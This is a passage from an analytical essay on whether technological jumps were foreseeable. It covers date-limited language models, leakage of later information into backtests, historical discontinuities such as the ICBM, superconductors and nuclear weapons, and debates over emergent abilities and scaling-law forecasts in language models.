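Recorded forecasts are the simplest substitute. If several careful forecasters gave an advance a 40% chance a year before it happened, then it was probably foreseeable to about that degree with the information they had. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, combine many judgments into a price that works as a rough probability. Some traders may be insiders, though, so the price can also reflect private information. Both substitutes depend on somebody having asked about the advance beforehand, so there is unlikely to be a forecast of an advance nobody thought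 of. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues note, the question also usually has to be well specified and have an unambiguous answer.

Language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date avoid this limitation. A researcher can ask such a model a new question long after the event, knowing which documents it was trained on, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text that was meant to end in 1913. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a series with one model for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained on the scientific papers and patents available by then. The SciTBERT models learn to fill in missing words, so a researcher can't simply ask them for a forecast.

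Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. They calculated surprise in bits from the probability the model gave each description, then divided by the description's length. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise may come from modern wording rather than the events themselves. Luo and colleagues found that style matters a good deal to such models. When they rewrote everyday reasoning questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

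As a harder test, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success without any later information would be strong evidence that the theory was within reach in 1911. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because today's date-limited models reason poorly. The better of TypewriterLM's two question-answering versions correctly explained and dated only 6% of the test events from before its cutoff.

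*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a "conservative lower bound". People can sometimes do better with the same information. Wu and colleagues gave human participants and the older model GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI advances. The participants correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, they answered after many of the events had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognized, they may still have known some of the outcomes.

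### When later information leaks into the test

The cutoff has to apply to the training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much easier alternative, telling strong modern models to ignore everything after a certain date, with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, even though their written reasoning showed slightly fewer signs of later knowledge.

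Keeping later information out of a model's training data is difficult too. Talkie can produce information about the Second World War and the United Nations, despite its 1930 cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in TypewriterLM to library records that date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes into the training data. As a result, the model had picked up some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They measured little leakage overall, as the model correctly recalled at most 0.1% of later events with the right year. But it also recalled few of the events it was supposed to learn about, so it could have absorbed later information that this test does not detect.

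Even a little leakage can badly distort a test of foreseeability. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y$$

*Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *w* is the strength of the pull. Suppose the forecast without leakage was 20% for an event that happened. With *w* at one half, the model gives 60%. The squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, which is 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give, and the apparent surprise falls from 2.3 bits to 0.7. In this model, leakage matters most for outcomes that surprised forecasters and received a lot of coverage, as many of the advances people argue about did.

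*DatedGPT* (2026) also found an effect in real models, comparing versions with yearly training cutoffs on a financial prediction task. Replacing the properly dated versions with one trained on later text raised returns from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Information about the future can also leak through the test itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write questions about the past already know what turned out to be important. A search engine restricted by date can also reveal later events. In one example, a search returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021.

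The standard check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable because a model also has more legitimate knowledge about the period near its cutoff. Four of the five leading models they tested failed a version of the check on questions whose answers could not have been in the training data. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers.

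Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, test models on events that they assume nobody could have predicted from the information provided. If a model predicts them anyway, its training data probably included later information about them. This test can expose such a leak, but it assumes the events were unforeseeable, so a researcher needs different events to test what was foreseeable.

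## Why neither answer settles the other

A verdict on discontinuity and a verdict on foreseeability rest on different information, which is why they can disagree. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an advance is a discontinuity depends on one metric: its past values, its new value, and the curve that a researcher draws through them.
2. Whether the advance was foreseeable depends on everything a competent reasoner could have known at the chosen date. That includes the metric's past, but also other metrics, scientific theory, and what laboratories and companies were building.
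3. This other information sometimes gives good reason to expect a jump of which the metric's past holds no hint. At other times it gives good reason to doubt an advance that would merely continue the trend.
4. So an advance can be off trend and foreseeable, or on trend and unforeseeable.

The third step is a historical claim, so it needs examples. The conclusion is only that neither verdict implies the other, not that they are unrelated. The reasoner knows the metric's past, and someone who knew nothing else should have thought a large departure from a steady trend improbable. So if an advance broke such a trend, that is some evidence that people did not expect it, though the history of technology suggests that this evidence can be weak.

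### All four combinations

| | Far off trend | On or near trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable shortly beforehand** | Second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866); intercontinental missile (1957) | Chess program overtakes the world champion (1997) |
| **Unexpected a few years beforehand** | Superconductor at 93 kelvin (1987) | Superconductor at 35 kelvin (1986) |

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. Then a telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month before it failed. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace estimates that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The second working cable, in 1866, was nearly 80 times as fast for a message of 140 characters. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of 1,335 years, even with the first cable included in the trend.

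A well-informed person in 1865 nevertheless had good reason to expect it. A cable had already worked once, and the businessman Cyrus West Field, who led all five attempts, was still trying. That year's attempt laid more than a thousand miles of cable before it broke and the crew lost the end at sea. The date was harder to predict than the achievement. Grace attributes most of the eight-year delay to a lack of support, and thinks Field's persistence may have brought the cable forward by years.

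The intercontinental missile is a better example, because the size of its jump was predictable too. In 1945 the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was a plane flying at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, cutting the trip from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* treats this as a discontinuity of about 500 years.

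A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its average speed over the ground is then

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}.$$

For the shortest Atlantic crossing, roughly 1,600 miles, this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. Any missile able to cross the ocean would therefore travel at about 24 times the 1945 record speed, and none could start by crossing at 400 knots and get faster from there.

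This did not make a jump inevitable. If rockets had improved only as fast as planes, planes might have reached missile speeds before any rocket had the range. But rockets were improving faster, and Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump. She was writing six decades later about what people could have known, but there is also some evidence of what they actually thought. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US Air Force leaders in the 1940s already saw the potential of intercontinental missiles, although they expected to rely on bombers at long range for the next ten years. They foresaw the kind of weapon and roughly how far off it was, which is not the same as forecasting its effect on a speed record.

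The superconductor discovered in 1986 is the opposite case, an advance that stayed near its trend but still came as a surprise. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1973, the record for that temperature rose from about 4 to 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Then researchers found it at 35 kelvin, in a ceramic rather than an alloy.

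AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this 26 years ahead of a linear trend. It was not a clear break, though, and Grace describes the material as surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. The choice of curve matters a great deal here. On an exponential through the same two earlier records, the discontinuity is only about two years:

$$\frac{\ln(35/23.2)}{\ln(23.2/4.15)/62.5} - 12.7 \approx 2$$

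That exponential reaches 33 kelvin in 1986, above the supposed limit. So someone who extended the temperature record without knowing the theory could have been less surprised than a physicist. Knowing more usually helps a forecaster, but part of what the experts believed here was wrong.

A related ceramic, discovered in 1987, superconducts at up to 93 kelvin, which was 140 years ahead of the linear trend and about 33 years ahead of the exponential one. Whether this jump was foreseeable depends on whether one asks before or after the discovery of 1986. In 1985, physicists had a theoretical reason to think it impossible. By the end of 1986, the discovery had disproved the supposed limit, and researchers knew which family of materials to search. They could then have predicted higher temperatures in similar ceramics with some confidence. Predicting the size of the jump would have been much harder,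 since the record had never risen by more than about 12 kelvin in one step and now rose by 58. AI Impacts cites no forecast from those months, so the jump counts as unforeseen, with the qualification that some further rise was predictable by the end of 1986.

Many advances are neither surprising nor off trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly that Grace remarks on a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. This steadiness let Russell and Norvig predict the right year for Kasparov's defeat. Early in 2017, the researcher Miles Brundage gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, the best AI system would have a median score of 300% to 500% across about fifty Atari games. On this scale, 100% is the score of a professional game tester, and the best result in 2016 had been about 150%. He got the range by extending the trend by eye. His *Review of my 2017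 Forecasts* (2018) reports that a system called Ape-X reached 434%, an outcome that carried only 0.3 bits of surprise for him.

Brundage's forecast was right about calendar time but would have been wrong about progress at a fixed level of compute. Ape-X used far more compute than earlier systems, and the best score he knew of from a system with resources comparable to theirs was 223%.

AI Impacts originally meant to collect evidence on foreseeability too. Its records have space for evidence that people anticipated each jump, any clear reason they might have, and a guess at how many years ahead major governments anticipated it. The team never filled these in. It noted only, for some of the jumps, whether its own researchers or the person who suggested the case had expected one. Its figures in years therefore measure only discontinuity, and any case for calling these jumps foreseeable has to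 rest on other evidence.

### Nuclear weapons and the choice of date

How foreseeable a jump is, unlike the size of the discontinuity, depends on the date from which one tries to predict it. Nuclear weapons show how quickly foreseeability can change. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram.

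In 1935 a careful reasoner would have given such a weapon in 1945 a very low probability. Physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission, and according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons possible even a few years before their first use. By 1942 the probability a reasoner would have given depended on what they knew. Scientists in the American project knew that the government was making an enormous effort, which eventually cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, while the public knew nothing of it. In early July 1945, days before the first test, the project's staff had strong grounds to expect a vast explosion, and an outsider still had almost none. The same 7,000-year jump was therefore foreseeable to some people and not to others.

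In this case, late discovery also caused both the jump and the surprise. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realized one was feasible, so physicists must have discovered the possibility after it was already worth pursuing. If they had understood fission decades earlier, people would have had longer to see the weapon coming, and there might have been time to build cheaper, weaker versions first. Late discovery is one reason surprise and discontinuity often go together, even though neither requires the other.

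### A jump that one can calculate in advance

The missile case has a simple general form. Suppose the technology that holds a speed record starts at 100 and improves by 2% a year. A rival technology starts at 10 and improves by 20% a year, but its results don't count towards the record until it reaches 500, because it can't do the job at all below that speed.

The rival reaches the threshold after

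$$t^* = \frac{\ln(500/10)}{\ln 1.20} \approx 21.5 \text{ years.}$$

By then the incumbent has reached about 153, so the record leaps from 153 to 500. Left to itself, the incumbent would have needed

$$\frac{\ln(500/100)}{\ln 1.02} \approx 81.3 \text{ years}$$

to get to 500. The discontinuity is the difference between these two waiting times, 81.3 − 21.5, or about 60 years of progress. Afterwards the record rises by 20% a year instead of 2%, so a slope change comes with the level jump.

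Only the record changes abruptly in this story. Both technologies improve at a constant rate, and the 21.5-year and 60-year results follow from five numbers that an observer could know at the start. But an observer who has only the record sees 21 years of steady 2% growth and then a leap.

The jump depends on the threshold. Without it, the rival would take over after about 14 years, when both technologies stood at 132, and the record would bend sharply upwards but not jump. With it, another seven years of the rival's progress enters the record all at once. The same structure appears in Grace's account of the first nonstop transatlantic flight, where planes had to gain range before their speed could count.

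A forecaster would rarely know the rival's growth rate exactly. If it were 15% a year instead of 20%, the jump would come after 28 years and equal about 53 years of progress. At 25%, it would come after 17.5 years and equal about 64. The date moves by more than ten years across this range, while the size stays within about six or seven years of the original estimate. So the size is easier to predict than the date here, which might be surprising given how steady the metric looks beforehand.

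The calculation requires knowing where the threshold is. If a weapon has to cross an ocean, people can measure the distance on a map. But when a technology becomes useful only once it is reliable enough, people may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. In that case, they couldn't calculate the date in advance even if they knew both growth rates perfectly.

### Whether a better graph removes the jump

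Someone could object that these examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a discontinuity is only the surprise of a person looking at one graph. Anyone who had plotted rocket speeds instead of the fastest Atlantic crossing would have seen a smooth line. On this view, a better graph removes the jump, and the discontinuity question becomes part of the foreseeability question.

A discontinuity is a jump in a particular metric, and another metric often changes more smoothly. Nuclear weapons broke the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, although the evidence is weak. The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* similarly estimates that during World War II the bombs cost about as much to make, per ton of TNT equivalent, as conventional explosives. With development costs included, they cost about as much per person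 killed as firebombing. They were about ten times cheaper only by 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred weapons. AI Impacts suggests looking for metrics that don't change abruptly, since their trends are easier to forecast.

But a smooth graph does not make the gap between successive systems any smaller. In the threshold model, the rival passes through speeds of 200, 300 and 400 but can't do the job at any of them, so users go straight from 153 to 500. Similarly, a government facing missiles in 1957 did not have a few years to rebuild its defences while the time weapons took to arrive fell from six hours to three, then to one. Even if its planners had predicted the change exactly, they would still have had to deal with all of it at once.

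The cost of nuclear explosives also does not capture everything that mattered about them. Even if their cost per ton of explosive was ordinary, the new bombs were thousands of times as powerful as earlier bombs of the same weight, so a single plane could carry what had previously taken a fleet.

The distance between a new result and the old trend is also the same for everyone, while surprise varies from person to person, as it did between the bomb's builders and the public in July 1945. The 1986 superconductor is further evidence against the objection that jumps are just the surprise of people who look at one graph. The objection implies that those people should be more surprised than everybody else, but if they had used the exponential curve, they would have been less surprised than the experts.

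Finally, a better graph helps a forecaster only if she can pick it out beforehand. Almost any technology has dozens of measurable features, and after a jump somebody can usually find one that rose smoothly. A forecaster in the 1940s could have picked rocket speed, because the link between speed and range was ordinary physics by then. The cost of explosives may also have stayed close to its trend, but nobody could have used that trend in 1935 to predict an atomic bomb.

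### AlphaGo, a contested case

AlphaGo is a disputed example from AI. Yudkowsky cited it as a program that broke a trend with little new technology. In their debate on takeoff, he and Christiano disagreed about whether to expect an AI with most of a later system's technology to have a good part of that system's impact. Yudkowsky did not expect this, and he argued that AlphaGo's technical precursors would not form a smooth rise leading up to it on a graph of playing strength.

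If Yudkowsky is right, AlphaGo used a familiar method but broke the trend in computer Go. When DeepMind revealed the program in January 2016, he put it at least a decade ahead of that trend. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) gives several reasons to think the break was smaller than it looked. Brundage wrote it after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, but before its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

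One reason is that the comparison in DeepMind's paper left out the latest rivals, which had begun to use neural networks and were improving quickly. Facebook's program, the work of one or two people, had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months. A new version of Zen, an established program, had briefly reached an even higher rank that January.

Hardware made a larger difference. The biggest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage knew of. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best established programs. Changing the hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule,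 but that it is not obvious whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

These two accounts conflict only on the size of AlphaGo's jump in playing strength over time, which Yudkowsky put at a decade or more and Brundage at perhaps a few years. Brundage's other doubts concern playing strength relative to inputs, where a sudden increase in spending could explain most of the gain. AlphaGo could have broken the trend in playing strength over time without breaking the trend relative to inputs.

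The evidence on foreseeability is more mixed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, had expected such a victory to take another ten years. But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had helped to solve a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take at most five years. At a meeting around the same time, experts on game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. No one had polled experts systematically, so Brundage distrusts the claim that the field as a whole was wrong by a decade.

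In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended a graph of progress in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had made the forecast again in 2015. AlphaGo was therefore slightly late by the 2011 trend but early by the slower, more recent one. The 2011 forecast is good evidence that someone could predict roughly when computers would master Go, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo was on trend when it arrived.

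Brundage uses both the forecasts and the hardware figures as reasons to lower one combined estimate of AlphaGo's "size/suddenness/significance". The hardware figures are relevant to size because they indicate how much of the gain came from inputs, but the opinions of Coulom and Bowling are relevant only to who should have been surprised. If every expert had agreed with Bowling, AlphaGo would still have been just as far ahead of the other programs.

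## Abrupt test scores from steady improvement in language models

In research on language models, one definition joined the questions of discontinuity and foreseeability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude from this that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. The definition describes the shape of a curve, in which scores stay near the level of random guessing as models grow and then rise well above it, while the conclusion is about what a forecaster could have known.

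One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion parameters.

Another example seems to have surprised people who knew the technology well. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw only one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later scored well above chance without any such change, by scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

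The "thus" holds if a forecaster has only the score, because extending a flat line gives a flat line. But small models can give other signs of what is coming, and Wei and colleagues found one. On six emergent tasks they also measured loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. Loss was already falling among models whose scores were still near chance, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply.

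### Fifty correct steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model's chance of completing the task is *p*⁵⁰. At 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time, and at 99%, about 60% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
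| Success on the whole task | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 36.4% | 60.5% |

The early part of this rise is easy to miss. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model with 90% accuracy per step would score zero about 60% of the time.

How sudden the rise looks also depends on how many models people train. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the error per step. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% then takes roughly 2,000 times as much compute. A developer who trained a model at each tenfold increase would see success rates of 0.5%, 7.7%, 28% and 53%, a rise that is fast but hardly unexpected. A developer who trained only the smallest and largest models would see a sudden jump.

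Anyone who had measured accuracy on the individual steps could have predicted this leap, but its size would have been harder to predict. A forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per step, plus or minus one percentage point, has to allow for a task success rate from about 22% to about 60%. The range is this wide for the same reason the leap occurs, which is that small changes in per-step accuracy produce large changes in the task score.

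### The same answers under different metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of calculation to challenge the idea of emergence. They separated its two parts, which they called sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that the choice of metric could produce both. Their model starts from the finding that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model has *N* parameters and the answer is *L* tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), then

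$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}, \qquad \text{edit distance} \approx L\left(1-e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right).$$

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so the chance of getting each token right rises towards 1 as *N* grows. An answer counts as accurate only if every token is right. Edit distance is roughly the number of wrong tokens, so a nearly correct answer gets partial credit. The formula treats errors as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is false, but say it is close enough to reproduce the published curves.

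They tested this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

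A survey of published results supported the same conclusion. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise. This figure partly reflects how common the two metrics are, so rescoring the same results with a different metric gives better evidence. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps also disappeared. They could even create jumps in image models that nobody had thought showed any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

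These results are strong evidence that a sharp rise in a score need not mean a sharp change in the model. They are weaker evidence about whether such a rise can be predicted, because the team rescored existing models and did not use the edit distances of small models to forecast the accuracy of a larger one.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later study with the same lead author, found that this last step is often difficult. The study examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's result followed the compute used to train it. On the science benchmark that serves as its main example, the probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share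 fell to about 40% once that probability was compared with the probabilities of the wrong options. Using the Brier score did not raise the share, and using accuracy lowered it further.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the likeliest wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the correct answer 6%, but the same wrong option 7%. The probability of the correct answer has tripled, but the model now gets the question wrong. So a metric such as the correct answer's probability can improve smoothly and still be a poor basis for forecasting test scores, because a forecaster also needs to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

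### Jumps that remain on a smooth metric

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks in which scores rose sharply even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and writing out words from phonetic symbols. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that the lack of partial credit can at best partly explain the jumps on classification tasks such as Word in Context.

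Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text. They plotted test results against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, it stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. On the exam questions, the turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

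The turning point was in nearly the same place for models of different sizes, so a developer who knew it could estimate when the next model would reach it. But the team found the value, 2.2, by training models past it. Someone with only the weaker models would have seen a flat line and couldn't have told where it would end. The value also depends on the mixture of training text and how that text is divided into tokens, so it does not carry over directly to other developers' models.

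More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that researchers usually train one model at each size. For their own study, they trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. The groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error.

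The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. If that share rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each size may well see only the largest succeed and conclude that the ability requires that size. Another researcher may see the smallest succeed. Zhao and colleagues did find a size below which no model succeeded, but it was much smaller than the size at which most did.

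Training large models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the researchers instead reset the last layer of an existing model, Qwen2.5, 80 times and trained it further each time. At half a billion parameters, with a tenth of the training data taken from the MMLU exam benchmark, the results again split into two groups. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the models did about as well as random guessing or better. This method differs substantially from training a leading model from scratch, so it remains uncertain how much chance affects whether a leading model gains an ability. If it matters a lot, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability that a particular model will have the ability.

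*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. They do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### The score that people care about

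The argument from smooth metrics also faces an objection that applies however many jumps they remove. A user who needs a 50-step task done gets little from a model that does 45 steps correctly. As with the missiles of 1957, a smoother graph does not make the practical change any smaller. Hu, Liu and colleagues make this objection to the 2023 paper in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They argue that a different metric cannot explain a sudden rise in the one people wanted to know about.

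Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that capabilities improve fairly continuously, but they doubt that finding a smoothly rising alternative measure supports this assumption. People often discover a new ability by using a model, and the ability's usefulness depends on whether the model completes the task. Researchers may then look for a measure that rose smoothly, and find one only because they know which ability to examine. Shah and colleagues say that a focus on such measures "may be hindsight bias", the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known.

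I find it useful to separate cases here.

In the 50-step example, the task's structure suggests the step measure, so a forecaster could have chosen it before any model succeeded. Word in Context has no such steps to count. For code, Shah and colleagues note that the share of programs that pass their tests has no straightforward smooth substitute.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree always means the same increase in temperature. If so, the smooth step measure is no more "true" than the task score, and both are legitimate.

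Shah and colleagues still think that dramatic jumps are rare. On most tasks with reported emergence, scores rose by no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases of a score going from chance to above 90%. They describe two of these, one with GPT-3 and one with GPT-4, and each involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute.

Their evidence mostly concerns scale, but a new way of using a model can also produce a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Nobody could have predicted the discovery of this method from a curve fitted to model size.

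### Predictions tested on stronger models

The best answer to the charge of hindsight is to choose the measure and make the forecast before seeing the result. An early attempt to find a pattern, the 2022 forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, found almost no correlation between how much PaLM improved on a task from 8 to 62 billion parameters and how much it improved on the same task from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04). But the post compared only two steps in size, and on an S-shaped curve a fast rise often comes just before a slow one.

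Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used more data, from 36 model sizes across 11 designs. It fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of weaker models and checked them against stronger models left out of the fit. For models with ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 percentage points on a broad set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. Owen (2024) reports an average error of 18 points for individual tasks. The method also does badly when all the available models are weak, because it needs some progress to work with. These were tests on past results, so the researchers could have known roughly what the curves should look like.

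Hu and colleagues tried to detect progress where ordinary tests show none. They had a model answer the same question until it got one or two answers right, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts, and estimated its success rate from the number of attempts. This method can detect a success rate of one in 100,000, which would show up as zero on a normal test. It does not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model can often get those right by guessing.

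They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems. It solved 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. This was their best result, and errors reached 21% elsewhere across the three tasks and two curve-fitting methods they report. The model still failed about 94% of the programming problems, so the forecast covered the slow early part of the rise and not the leap.

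On five of eight further tasks, success rose faster than Hu and colleagues' formula allowed. The 50-step calculation does not explain this, because they show that requiring several steps bends the curve in the opposite direction, as the hardest step comes to limit overall success. They could fit the five curves by assuming that a model contains two competing mechanisms for solving the task, but they say that they only fitted these cases and did not predict them.

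*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is the clearest test of whether abrupt jumps in scores can be predicted in advance. Ruan and colleagues collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. They then related these numbers to scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and questions in Persian. They could often predict where scores would rise sharply among stronger models by using mainly weaker ones, some of which scored only slightly above chance.

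*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (May 2024) included formulas for predicting benchmark scores, with a commitment to check them on future models. By September the formulas were tested on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used to fit them, and the predictions held up well. But the formulas take a new model's scores on other benchmarks as their input, so a developer can use them to predict what else a model can probably do only once it exists. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) adds that predicting from compute within one model family ignores better algorithms in later families, and so would underestimate future scores.

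Later work has not settled how widely such methods apply. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyses data from earlier studies and finds that most of the tasks have no predictable relationship with scale. A relationship that holds in one set-up may also fail in another. But according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Krajewski and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy often follows a simple curve in training compute under controlled conditions. The same paper notes that such trends often break down in realistic settings, where developers train models in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolating task performance as a challenge even with carefully constructed metrics.

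The two findings are compatible if prediction works mainly when a developer keeps the training method fixed, but such predictions would then be less useful for forecasting the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

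Among the smooth measures, Ruan and colleagues' three-number summary has the best claim to have predicted results in advance. Hu and colleagues' success rates also predicted a larger model's results, but only at the low end of the curve, and Epoch AI's compute curves passed a test on past data for broad averages. Edit distance, the loss threshold of 2.2 and the two-mechanism curve described jumps that had already happened. In all the successful tests, some existing model had already shown the ability, so none of them shows that a forecaster could have predicted its first appearance.

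## Hindsight bias and the standards for calling an advance foreseen

People usually ask whether an advance was foreseeable only after it has happened, when they already know where the earlier evidence led. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how this knowledge distorts judgment. Their results are the main reason to ask for a written forecast before calling an advance foreseen.

### Judging an outcome after learning it

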